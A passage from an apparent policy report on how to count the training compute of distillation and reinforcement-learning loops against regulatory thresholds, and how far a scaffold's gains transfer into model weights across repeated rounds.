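In the **outside-teacher loop**, the developer trains the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text as in the small loop, but another company's model produced the runs. The update still takes 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The developer does not know how much compute it took to generate the runs, because the other company has not disclosed how many active parameters its model has. A developer who obtained a finished collection of runs may also not know how many attempts were discarded.

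| Loop | Tokens generated | Tokens trained on | Generation compute (FLOP) | Update compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.2 billion | 0.3 billion | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 5.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Search-heavy | 1.92 trillion | 30 billion | 1.5 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²¹ |
| Outside-teacher | May be unknown | 0.3 billion | Unknown to the trainer | 5.8 × 10¹⁹ |

This information is often missing. Erben and colleagues cite UltraFeedback, a training dataset whose makers used 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. A rough bound is still possible. If the outside teacher had 400 billion active parameters and made the same 40,000 attempts, it would have used about 10²¹ FLOP, which is 17 times the compute of the update but only a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold.

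A published example falls between the small loop and the search-heavy one. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on 5,000 travel-planning cases, kept 1,198 successful runs, and trained students of 3 and 7 billion parameters on them for four epochs. If the teacher uses 37 billion parameters per token, as V3 does, and the discarded runs were as long as the kept ones, generation took about 1.8 times as much compute as the update for the larger student and 4.3 times as much for the smaller one. The acceptance rate was almost the same as in the small loop, but the teacher's size raised the ratio of generation to update compute, and the repeated epochs lowered it.

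### AlphaGo Zero as a check on the formula

AlphaGo Zero, which searched 1,600 continuations per move, is an extreme case of using more compute for generation than for training. Erben and colleagues estimate that the program used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate a move and 10¹¹ FLOP to train on it, a ratio of 540.

The formula gives nearly the same answer. If each continuation needs one forward pass through the network, generating a move takes 1,600 passes. Training on the move takes as much compute as three passes, so the ratio should be 1,600/3, or about 533. In the terms used for language models, AlphaGo Zero had an acceptance rate of 1 in 1,600. Both of the study's figures are estimates and may rest on the same rules of thumb, so the agreement confirms the arithmetic but is not a measurement of the compute DeepMind used.

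A language-model developer would have to keep only about one run in 1,600 to reach a ratio of generation to training compute of 540. Keeping one in 64 gives a ratio of 21. Generation therefore takes a smaller share of the compute in these loops than in AlphaGo Zero, but a count that omitted it would still miss 96 per cent of the compute in the search-heavy loop and 57 per cent in the small one, compared with 99.8 per cent of the compute per move in AlphaGo Zero.

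### Why chip-hours give a different answer

Developers often report how many hours their chips ran, and outsiders such as cloud companies can usually see hours more easily than operations. To convert hours to FLOP, Erben and colleagues multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the utilisation, the share of peak speed the chips actually reach. Utilisation in language-model training is typically 20 to 60 per cent.

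Generation usually uses much less of a chip's arithmetic capacity. A model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to load the weights from memory repeatedly, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Some runs also take far longer than others, which can leave processors idle. *RL in the Wild* (2025) recorded one processor falling to zero utilisation late in the generation phase while another was still active.

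Generation can therefore take up most of the running time without accounting for most of the operations. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation can take 70 per cent of the computing resources in reinforcement learning when answers may be up to 16,000 tokens long. Under the formula, generation accounts for only 25 per cent of the operations if training uses every answer once. The two figures are consistent if the chips work about seven times more slowly during generation. *Selective Rollout* (2026) found that generation took about 95 per cent of the running time for agents in a simulated household.

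Fine-tuning can also take longer than generation. In *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026), generating an initial set of runs took about 6 hours and fine-tuning on it took about 12, because the fine-tuning went through the data ten times. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that generation's share of running time depends on the size of the model, the task, the number of attempts, the length of the runs and the compute needed to score them. No single percentage would therefore convert between generation time and training time.

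A regulator would overestimate a loop's FLOP by multiplying all of its chip-hours by the utilisation typical of training. Erben and colleagues still prefer hardware measurement as the main method, partly because it automatically includes search and discarded attempts. However, it cannot separate generation from updates when both run on the same chips, so a regulator applying a rule that counts only updates would need the parameter-based formula and the developer's records of what it trained on.

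### What developers have disclosed about post-training

The closest public evidence on the size of real loops comes from companies that publish their models' weights, especially DeepSeek. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training, which is about 0.2 per cent of the total. Post-training included distilling reasoning ability from the company's R1 series of models, but the report does not separately list the GPU-hours used to produce the distillation data, so it is unclear whether the 5,000 hours include them.

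R1 itself needed more compute. DeepSeek built it on V3 and later reported using 147,000 GPU-hours, including 101,000 for the reinforcement learning of a first version, R1-Zero. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts the R1-Zero training at 3.75 per cent of V3's pre-training compute. All the stages of R1 together took about 5.5 per cent as many GPU-hours as V3's pre-training.

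Before DeepSeek published the hours, Epoch AI had made a much higher estimate of 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP for the reinforcement learning, against about 3 × 10²⁴ for pre-training. Erben and colleagues relied on this estimate when they wrote that DeepSeek had devoted about 20 per cent of R1's compute to post-training. Epoch AI had assumed 65,536 answers per training step, based on DeepSeek's earlier work, and called this the largest source of uncertainty. At the utilisation that Epoch AI calculated for pre-training, the 101,000 hours amount to about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of the estimate. The true figure is probably lower still, because much of the time went into generation.

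One step in making R1 had similar proportions to the small loop. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on about 800,000 samples, 600,000 of them reasoning records from an intermediate version of the model. If the samples averaged 8,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes, two epochs took about 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used in pre-training. DeepSeek reported another 5,000 GPU-hours for creating fine-tuning data, which is only about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP even if utilisation was as high as in pre-training.

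Other figures for large models are just as small, though they rest partly on guesses. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 1 per cent of its pre-training compute. For Tülu 405B, a version of the Llama model that the Allen Institute for AI trained further, they calculate that learning from pairs of better and worse answers took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude less than the original training.

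Post-training's share of compute has been growing at DeepSeek. The technical report for V3.2, a model released in December 2025 that DeepSeek describes as built for agents, puts the post-training budget at more than 10 per cent of the pre-training cost (DeepSeek, 2025). That budget includes all kinds of reinforcement learning, so it is an upper limit on the budget for distillation runs. Closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic may use a larger share, which the figures for open-weight models can't rule out.

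Research doesn't reliably predict how far reinforcement learning's share of training compute will rise. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a scaling law to experiments and concludes that the share should grow with the total budget. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning's best share first rises with the budget and then falls, with pre-training always getting the most. The first result extrapolates from experiments that include models of only 20 million parameters, and the second comes from a simplified mathematical model, so neither is much help in predicting what the largest developers will do.

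### When generation changes the total

A compute threshold applies to a model's total compute, including pre-training. Pre-training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6 × N × D operations, and generating G tokens with a model of the same size takes 2 × N × G. Generation therefore adds a fraction G / (3D) to the pre-training compute. To add 10 per cent, a developer has to generate about 0.3 tokens for every token of pre-training data.

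DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. If the models in the worked loops had been trained on as many, generation in the search-heavy loop would add 4.3 per cent to pre-training compute, and the update another 0.2 per cent. The entire small loop would add less than 0.005 per cent, even though counting generation more than doubles that loop's compute.

Repeating the loop can make the difference larger. The model from the first section had used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which left 10²⁴ before the EU threshold. If each round used as much compute as the search-heavy loop, the model would cross the threshold in the seventh round with generation included, but only in the 139th with updates alone. If each round used as little as the small loop, crossing would take more than 7,000 rounds even with everything included. Falling inference prices make more rounds affordable, but a lower price for the same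 operations does not change how many rounds it takes to cross the threshold.

The gap between counts that include generation and those that don't widens when a developer restarts every round from the original weights, as Zelikman and colleagues did with STaR. A narrow count of the training that directly produced the final weights would add only the last round's update to pre-training, however many rounds came before, while a count that includes generation would grow with each round. Whether a law includes generation is a legal question, but the answer can change whether a model exceeds the limit only if the loop generates enough tokens or the model is already close enough to the limit.

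Measurement error makes close cases hard to settle. Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based and parameter-based estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. For the model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an error of that size is several times larger than the 10²⁴ FLOP it had left, so the choice of method could affect the total more than six rounds of the search-heavy loop.

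## Measuring how much of a scaffold's gain reaches the weights

An inspector cannot infer what a distillation loop achieved from how much compute it used. Training a model on a scaffold's successful runs may let the model do without the scaffold, or may only teach it to work better inside the scaffold. Distinguishing these outcomes takes four scores, and the experiments described below report at most three in their main results.

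### Four scores on the same tasks

The test runs the model before and after training, each time with and without its scaffold. Suppose a bug-fixing model solves these shares of 500 bugs:

| | Without scaffold | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 50% |
| After training | 41% | 56% |

The scaffold adds 30 percentage points to the untrained model. Training adds 21 points without the scaffold, so the share of the gain that reached the weights is

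share transferred = (trained alone − base alone) / (base with scaffold − base alone)

= (41 − 20) / (50 − 20) = 70%

The scaffold still helps the trained model, but it now adds 15 points instead of 30.

A developer who tested the model only inside its scaffold would report a gain of 6 points, from 50 to 56 per cent. The developer would report the same gain even if the trained model still solved only 20 per cent of the bugs without the scaffold, which would mean that none of the scaffold's gain had reached the weights. The scores with the scaffold still matter to a regulator, because anyone with the weights can add a public scaffold.

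The share is imprecise because it divides one difference by another. If the runs are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval in this example goes from about 52 to 88 per cent. With 90 bugs instead of 500, it would go from about 28 to 112 per cent.

All the runs also need the same tasks, tools and limits. Luo and colleagues' survey of agent distillation defines an agent's competence as the expected score of the whole agent in a given environment and within a given budget. If the scaffold allows four attempts, a run without the scaffold must allow only one. Some models can't act without software around them. For example, a model that operates a desktop needs a program to send it screenshots and carry out its clicks. For these models, the sensible baseline is the simplest harness that lets the model act, and the scaffold is whatever the developer adds to it, such as memory or retries.

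The formula assumes that the teacher is the student model running inside a scaffold. When the teacher is a larger model, the student may learn things that no scaffold would have given it. Researchers can then report how much of the gap to the teacher the training closed, but this doesn't measure how much of a scaffold's gain reached the weights.

Training can have three different results:

- The model no longer needs the scaffold. Its score alone rises towards the score it used to get with the scaffold.
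- The model uses the scaffold better. Its score with the scaffold rises, while its score alone barely changes.
- The model has learned the benchmark's format, for example how to write a command that the test software accepts. Its score rises in that set-up and falls back in a different one.

Testing for the last of these requires another harness or unfamiliar tasks, because all four scores come from one benchmark.

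### Training written guidance into the model

Gao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a model can learn to do without part of its scaffold. They used the student's starting model, with written guidance added, as the teacher, then tested the student without the guidance. The teacher never changed, so the eight rounds of training amount to a single distillation.

Their main results do not include the untrained model's score with the guidance, which the formula needs. But no score can exceed 100 per cent, which sets a lower limit on the share transferred. On ToolQA, a set of questions that require lookup tools, the untrained 8-billion-weight model scored 17.2 per cent without the guidance, so the guidance could have added at most 82.8 points. Plain imitation of the teacher's runs added 64.5 points, so the share is at least 78 per cent.

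| Environment | Before training, no guidance | After training, no guidance | Lowest possible share transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolQA (lookup tools) | 17.2% | 81.7% | 78% |
| OfficeBench (office tasks) | 7.0% | 70.9% | 69% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household) | 37.2% | 69.7% | 52% |
| WebShop (imitation online shop) | 6.6% | 70.2% | 68% |

Training also cut the average number of actions per task on ToolQA from 11.3 to 6.3, so each task needed less inference.

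These limits count every improvement as transfer from the guidance, including any that came from learning how to phrase commands. Gao and colleagues also turned off the model's extended reasoning, which probably lowered the starting scores. The training and test tasks came from the same four environments, and the guidance was about those environments.

Written guidance is also a scaffold that is easy to train into a model, because it is only text the model reads. During the test, the model still had its tools and could still act and read the results in a cycle. The experiment therefore does not contradict the proof by Gai and colleagues, which concerns a scaffold that runs a long search for the model.

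### Getting more out of the same scaffold

Other experiments keep the scaffold in place throughout. *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks too long to fit in the model's context window. When the record of the task nears the window's limit, the software clears it, and the agent can recover only what it has written to files. Student models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters each worked through 6,400 episodes, while a 27-billion-parameter teacher scored every token they wrote.

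On 640 test tasks, the teacher's success rate was 76.0 per cent. The smaller student's rate rose from 45.3 to 64.6 per cent, which closed 63 per cent of its gap with the teacher. The larger student's rate rose from 54.2 to 66.5 per cent, which closed 56 per cent of its gap. Five repetitions with the smaller student, using different random seeds, gave almost the same average.

The benefit depended heavily on the kind of work. The smaller student's success rate on business tasks rose from 39.8 to 81.2 per cent, but on software repair it rose only from 27.3 to 37.5 per cent, far below the teacher's 63.3. The students could use the file memory both before and after training, so the scores show that they got better at using it, but not how well they would do without it.

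*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a 7-billion-weight student with help from a 72-billion-weight teacher. The student attempts a task, the teacher corrects its earliest mistake, and the student continues from there. If the student then succeeds, the corrected run becomes training data. The paper fine-tunes the student on about 10,000 such runs, then applies reinforcement learning starting from points just before the student's original mistakes.

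| Training | Average score, eight mathematics and factual benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's complete runs | 43.0 |
| Fine-tuning on corrected runs | 46.1 |
| Corrected runs, then reinforcement learning | 52.3 |
| The 72-billion-weight teacher | 51.1 |

The fine-tuning took at most about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a tenth of the update compute in the small loop. This estimate uses the formula in the previous section, given that each run had at most 4,096 tokens and the student went through the runs three times.

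The main results omit the untrained student, so they don't show how much either method improved it. They do show that imitation alone left the student well short of the teacher. Two-thirds of the final model's lead over plain imitation came from reinforcement learning, during which the student learned partly from its own successes.

Lyu and colleagues also kept out of training 200 tasks that the student had failed even after repeated corrections. The final model solved 24 per cent of the mathematics tasks in this group and 26 per cent of the search tasks. Among 50 tasks that the student had newly learned to solve, they attributed only 12 per cent of the successes to more stable output, such as a correctly formed tool call in place of a malformed one. In most of the others, the student broke the problem down better, searched better or checked its answer.

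This is some of the best evidence that distilled agents learn more than a format. However, the researchers chose the tasks because the student had failed them, and the same model would probably have solved a few on a second attempt.

### When the gain is mostly valid commands

A model can fail an agent benchmark because it doesn't write its actions in the form the scaffold expects. *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reports three of the four scores, which show how large this effect can be. The teacher, a model with 32 billion weights that could search Wikipedia and run Python code, answered 3,000 questions once each. The researchers then used LoRA on four A100 processors to train four smaller models on the correct runs.

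| Student's weights | Untrained, no tools | Untrained, with tools | Trained, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.0 | 1.8 | 19.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 20.3 | 7.9 | 28.0 |
| 3 billion | 29.2 | 21.2 | 33.6 |
| 7 billion | 33.2 | 36.5 | 39.9 |

The figures are average scores on eight sets of questions. Before training, the tools lowered the three smaller models' scores, because these models often wrote code that was wrong or that the scaffold couldn't parse. The share transferred is meaningless for them, since the scaffold gave them no gain to transfer.

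Training raised the 3-billion-weight model's score with tools by 12.4 points, but the first 8 points only brought it up to the model's score without tools before training. On word problems with large numbers, the untrained model scored 60.2 per cent without tools and 25.8 per cent with them. After training, it scored 64.2 per cent with tools. On a set of college-level mathematics problems, the trained model with tools scored 54.0 per cent, still below the untrained model's 62.8 per cent without them.

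The 7-billion-weight model could already use the tools before training. Training raised its score with them by 3.4 points, closing about a third of the gap to the teacher. This gain is a better estimate of how much a competent model improves by learning to use its tools well, at least from a few thousand runs.

The missing score is the trained model's score without tools. Kang and colleagues trained separate students on the teacher's written reasoning, with no tools in training or testing. The 7-billion-weight model's average rose only from 33.2 to 33.5, and the 3-billion-weight model's fell from 29.2 to 27.7. Those students learned from different data, so their scores can't replace the missing one, but the results give little reason to expect a large gain without tools. Kang and colleagues also say that their method does not directly improve the models' core reasoning.

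The same question applies to the software experiment by Slinko and colleagues. Their student learned almost as much from failed runs as from successful ones, and it used the same scaffold before and after training, although the untrained model's score comes from an earlier paper. Much of what the student learned may therefore have been how to operate that scaffold.

Some developers train on trajectories for this purpose. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* first trains its model to use the tools of OpenHands, a widely used coding scaffold, and only then applies its main method. The training data for this first step are successful runs by a stronger model on SWE-Gym, an early collection of real bugs in Python projects. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that a model can learn such skills from relatively few runs. About 4,100 teacher runs gave their student an average score of 41.7, and roughly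 five times as much teacher data raised it only to 43.0.

An unfamiliar format can also make a method look useless. In the memory experiments, a rival method that made the student rewrite its memory at every step scored zero in all five kinds of task. After the researchers showed the student examples of the procedure, it averaged 51.8 per cent with the same method. Luo, Mao and colleagues avoided this problem by using ordinary file commands, which both models had learned in pre-training.

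A test of transfer should therefore include a control for format. The developer could train a copy of the model on a few hundred runs of very easy tasks, or use software that prevents the model from writing invalid commands, and use the resulting score as the baseline. Any further gain from the full training is more likely to be ability.

### Unfamiliar software and unfamiliar harnesses

A model that has learned something general should also improve on tasks unlike those it trained on. The most direct test is *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026), which built more than 10,000 tasks in 200 computer programs, from spreadsheets to medical imaging. The teacher, Kimi K2.5, made up to four attempts at each training task. The student, a model with 2 billion weights that reads the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard, then trained on about 2,000 successful runs.

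On new tasks in the same programs, the student completed 4.4 per cent of tasks in full after training, up from 1.6 per cent. Its average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 12.7 to 22.5 out of 100. The teacher completed 12.8 per cent and scored 37.1. The training therefore closed 40 per cent of the gap in average score but only 25 per cent of the gap in completed tasks.

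The researchers then trained a student on only a quarter of the programs. Its average score rose by 7.5 points in those programs, from 16.7 to 24.2, and by 1.8 points in the others, from 12.3 to 14.1. Students trained on a quarter or a half of the programs gained only 22 to 27 per cent as much in unfamiliar programs as they would have from training on all 200. Most of what this small model learned was specific to particular programs. Aggarwal and colleagues think larger models may generalise better, but they did not test this.

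A stronger teacher did not necessarily produce a stronger student. In a comparison on four programs, Claude Opus 4.5 outscored Kimi K2.5 by 53.5 to 39.8, but the student trained on Kimi's runs scored 25.3 and the one trained on Claude's scored 19.3. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest this may be because Kimi's runs include its full reasoning.

Two of the other experiments tested generalisation to tasks closer to the training tasks. Kang and colleagues trained on two sets of questions and tested on six others that needed the same tools. The 7-billion-weight model gained an average of 5.3 points on the sets it was trained on and 2.7 on the others, and its scores fell on the two sets of competition mathematics. Luo, Mao and colleagues report that their students also improved on two outside benchmarks of terminal and software work. Slinko and colleagues did not study generalisation.

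Lyu and colleagues say their four web-research benchmarks are entirely absent from the training data, but they list one of them, WebWalker, among the sources of their training questions. On the other three benchmarks, the final student averages 26.3 per cent, compared with 18.9 for plain imitation and 23.6 for the teacher. The gain over imitation therefore doesn't depend on WebWalker. The lead over the teacher is harder to interpret, because the student in this test came from a newer generation of models.

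A model can handle new tasks well and still depend on the commands of one scaffold, so its performance in unfamiliar harnesses needs a separate test. Some open projects for training software agents now vary the harness. *Orchard* (2026) fine-tunes a model on a teacher's runs and then applies reinforcement learning. It collects the runs in two harnesses, the full-featured OpenHands and a much simpler one, and compares how each affects the trained model. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) uses about 430,000 trajectories from several scaffolds and includes an evaluation across harnesses.

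That evaluation uses a version of the benchmark Terminal-Bench in which the maintainers had corrected 28 of the 89 tasks. Such changes can make two runs incomparable, so the developers compare scores only within one version.

The next table gives the scores in each study's main results. A dash means that those results do not include the score.

| Experiment | Base alone | Base with scaffold | Trained alone | Trained with scaffold |
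|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 8 billion weights, ToolQA (scaffold: written guidance) | 17.2 | – | 81.7 | – |
| Kang and colleagues, 7 billion weights | 33.2 | 36.5 | – | 39.9 |
| Luo, Mao and colleagues, 4 billion weights | – | 45.3 | – | 64.6 |
| Aggarwal and colleagues, average score | – | 12.7 | – | 22.5 |
| Slinko and colleagues, successful runs only | – | 7.0 | – | 30.9 |
| Lyu and colleagues, 7 billion weights, final model | – | – | – | 52.3 |

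Only the experiment with written guidance tested the trained model without the scaffold it had learned from. The studies of tools, file memory and software agents show that training improves the model inside its scaffold, but not how much of the scaffold's own benefit reached the weights.

Filling in the missing scores would often take little extra work. Aggarwal and colleagues also tried a scaffold in which a second model checks whether the agent has finished and tells it what is missing. This raised the share of very long tasks that Gemini 3 Flash completed from 11.5 to 14.0 per cent. A developer could train a model on the successful runs made with the checker and then test it without one. But with only 200 tasks, the original gain is just five more completed tasks, which is too few to usefully estimate what share of it reaches the weights.

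### Converting the gains into training compute

Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare with one another, and harder to compare with a legal limit in FLOP. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement. To calculate it:

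1. measure the score of a model trained with compute C;
2. measure its score with the enhancement;
3. estimate the compute C′ that would give an ordinary model the higher score;
4. divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means that the enhanced model does as well as an ordinary model trained with five times the compute. Davidson and colleagues applied the measure to published results and found gains above 5 for most of the enhancements they studied, and above 20 for some. Heim and Koessler cite these estimates when they defend counting only pre-training compute.

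Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 13 for OpenAI's WebGPT, from fine-tuning that took roughly 0.01 per cent of the original compute. This example resembles the loops discussed here. WebGPT learned from about 6,200 recordings of people answering questions with a web browser.

They could often establish only a lower bound, by finding a larger ordinary model that the enhanced one could beat. The same method works on the newer experiments. If models in one family were trained on equal amounts of text, the ratio of their sizes equals the ratio of their training compute.

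| Trained model | Larger model that it beat | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues: 2 billion weights, score 22.5 | 4 billion weights, 19.3 | At least 2 |
| Kang and colleagues: 1.5 billion weights with tools, 28.0 | 3 billion weights with tools, 21.2 | At least 2 |
| Luo, Mao and colleagues: 4 billion weights, 64.6 | 9 billion weights, 54.2 | At least 2.25 |
| Lyu and colleagues: 7 billion weights after reinforcement learning, 52.3 | 72 billion weights, 51.1 | At least 10 |

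The comparisons behind these bounds favor the student models, because the larger models did not get the extra training that the students received. If the bounds were typical, they would worry a regulator. A gain of 2 would let a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU threshold, perform like one trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

Some of those larger models also did poorly with the format. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, the untrained 3-billion-weight model scored 21.2 with tools but 29.2 without them, higher than the trained 1.5-billion-weight model's 28.0. At any size, no student trained by the basic method beats the next larger untrained model's better score, with or without tools. Students trained by a refined version of the method do, by a small margin, but they sample eight candidate actions at every step.

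The comparison also changes if the larger model gets the same training. In the memory experiments, the 9-billion-weight model led the 4-billion-weight one by 8.9 points before training but by only 1.9 after both had trained, perhaps because both were approaching the limits of the same teacher. But in the experiment by Kang and colleagues, the trained 7-billion-weight model still led the trained 3-billion-weight one by 6.3 points. Developers of models above a threshold also train on agent runs, so a smaller developer who does the same may be catching up with last year's models more than with current ones.

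Partial transfer can look smaller when measured as compute-equivalent gain than when measured by score. Suppose that, in the bug-fixing example, every tenfold increase in training compute raises the score by 15 points. The scaffold's 30-point gain is then equivalent to multiplying training compute by 100, and the 21 points that reached the weights are equivalent to multiplying it by about 25. The model keeps 70 per cent of the gain in score but only a quarter of the compute-equivalent gain.

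Davidson and colleagues note that the measure has no meaning when the ordinary model can't do the task at all, so they give no figure for many scaffolds. For example, a model without a harness can't operate a desktop, however much compute went into training it. They also note that the measure applies to one benchmark at a time. Toolformer, a model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, had a gain above 20 on some benchmarks and none on translation, even though it had a translation tool. More pre-training, by contrast, usually improves a model at many things at once.

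Later writers nonetheless use the estimates to describe AI progress as a whole. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth in effective training compute from pre-training at more than tenfold a year. It also discusses post-training enhancements, citing Davidson and colleagues, and says that with these included, the best models are improving as if training compute grew more than thirtyfold a year. Together, the two figures imply that post-training contributes a factor of about three each year on all tasks. The distillation experiments support a factor of that size only on tasks close to the training data. The small model that learned to operate computer programs lost most of its gain when it had to use a program it had not trained on.

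## Checking whether repeated rounds keep adding capability

A single round of distillation can at best bring a model up to the level it already reached with its scaffold. If each further round added as much as the first, a series of low-compute rounds could make a permitted model much more capable. If each round adds less than the one before, the total gain has a limit, and a regulator may be able to estimate it.

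### Ord's argument, premise by premise

Ord starts from a language model such as GPT-4o and asks what would happen if a developer treated it as DeepMind treated its Go program. For the loop to take off, four things must be true:

1. Extra inference makes the starting model, M₀, better. The developer lets it reason at length or search before it answers.
2. A new model, M₁, can learn to produce the amplified model's final answers without the hidden reasoning. It need not match the amplified M₀, but it must beat M₀ alone.
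3. Extra inference still helps M₁, so that the amplified M₁ beats the amplified M₀.
4. The developer can repeat this many times, and each round takes much less time than a new pre-training run.

The model might then improve a great deal before the process stopped working. Ord says this would arguably be a form of recursive self-improvement that could raise general ability, whereas earlier examples were mostly confined to narrow domains such as Go.

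The second premise requires the student to answer without reasoning first, which most agent loops don't train it to do. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), more reinforcement learning does not seem to fit more reasoning steps into a single pass through the network. Models have become better at single-pass reasoning, but apparently for other reasons.

The third premise determines whether the gains continue. In the bug-fixing example from the previous section, training halved the scaffold's advantage from 30 points to 15 and moved 70 per cent of the original advantage into the weights. Suppose every later round does the same with whatever advantage remains:

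| Rounds completed | Without scaffold | With scaffold | Scaffold's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| 1 | 41% | 56% | 15 points |
| 2 | 51.5% | 59% | 7.5 points |
| 3 | 56.8% | 60.5% | 3.8 points |

Both scores approach 62 per cent and stop there. If each round transfers a share s of the scaffold's advantage m, and the advantage then shrinks to a fraction r of its previous size, the rounds together add

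total gain = s × m / (1 − r)

If each round adds r times as much capability as the round before, the whole loop would add twice as much as its first round when r = 0.5 and ten times as much when r = 0.9. With r = 1, the gains would continue until the model ran out of harder tasks.

Ord says the process could fail because it plateaus quickly, needs a much larger model for each distillation, takes too many rounds or too long per round, or requires years of engineering. Eight months later, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) added that nobody had yet seen a laboratory use the method successfully on language models, which "should give pause". He also suggested it might work only in some domains, such as mathematics and coding.

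### What Go provided

AlphaGo Zero started with a network that knew nothing about Go, and each round of training followed 25,000 games of self-play. The program played 29 million games over 40 days, so Ord infers that it went through about 1,160 rounds. With search, it reached an estimated Elo rating of 5,185. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s, and a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one.

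The rounds stopped helping when the network could no longer get better at predicting the result of its own search. Without search, the final network had an Elo rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. With search, it rated 2,130 points higher. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. Even in its most successful example, then, the loop put professional-level play into the weights, but most of the superhuman strength still depended on search.

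Repeated rounds kept adding capability in Go for three reasons. The rules decide every game, so the verifier makes no mistakes. Self-play supplies unlimited new games against an opponent that improves at the same rate as the player. And the network can learn from almost any position, because search improves on the network's own moves.

Agents built on language models have only some of these advantages. For mathematics, a proof checker is nearly as reliable as the rules of Go, but a software project's tests may accept a wrong patch. Finding suitable tasks is a bigger problem, because a fixed collection of bugs does not get harder as the model improves. If the model makes eight attempts at a bug it fixes half the time, there is a 99 per cent chance that they include both successes and failures to learn from. The chance drops to 34 per cent for a bug the model fixes 95 per cent of the time,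 and to 8 per cent for one it fixes 1 per cent of the time. The developer can add harder bugs, but each one needs a reliable test.

Agents also usually lack a search that reliably improves each action. Another difference, described in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), is that a language model chooses among vastly more possible outputs than a Go player does, so it can't start from random play. It relies on pre-training to suggest sensible attempts, and attempts that depart far from what it learned there usually fail. Later training therefore mostly reinforces what the model already tended to do.

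### Rare successes and new abilities

Yue and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers gives a model new abilities, or only makes its rare successes frequent. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

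A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a pass@1 of 1 per cent and a pass@256 of 92 per cent.

Training can raise a model's average pass@1 while lowering its average pass@256. Suppose a model solves problem A in 10 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. After training, it solves A in 60 per cent of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 has risen from 6 to 30 per cent, but its average pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100 to 50 per cent.

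To estimate pass@k from a limited sample, researchers make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts drawn from the n would include at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers in 10 attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53 per cent.

In the search-heavy loop, the developer makes 64 attempts at each task and can train only on tasks that the model solves at least once. Pass@64 measures the share of tasks that meet this condition. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@64 unchanged, the next round will have no more tasks to train on than the last one did.

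Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the original models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On 30 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, the original version of a model with 7 billion weights solved 23 at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 sampled programming problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the original did not solve.

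The researchers' most useful experiment for judging repeated rounds followed one model through 450 training steps. In each step, the model answered 128 problems eight times apiece, a program checked the answers, and the researchers updated the weights. Each step was therefore a very small round of generating, checking and learning.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
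|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On new problems, the first 150 steps added 14.9 points to pass@1, the next 150 added 2.0 and the last 150 added 1.2. The score on the training problems kept climbing, probably because the model had by then worked through each of the 2,000 problems about 29 times. A developer who checked only the training problems would have missed the plateau. The share of new problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell throughout. STaR also reached a plateau.

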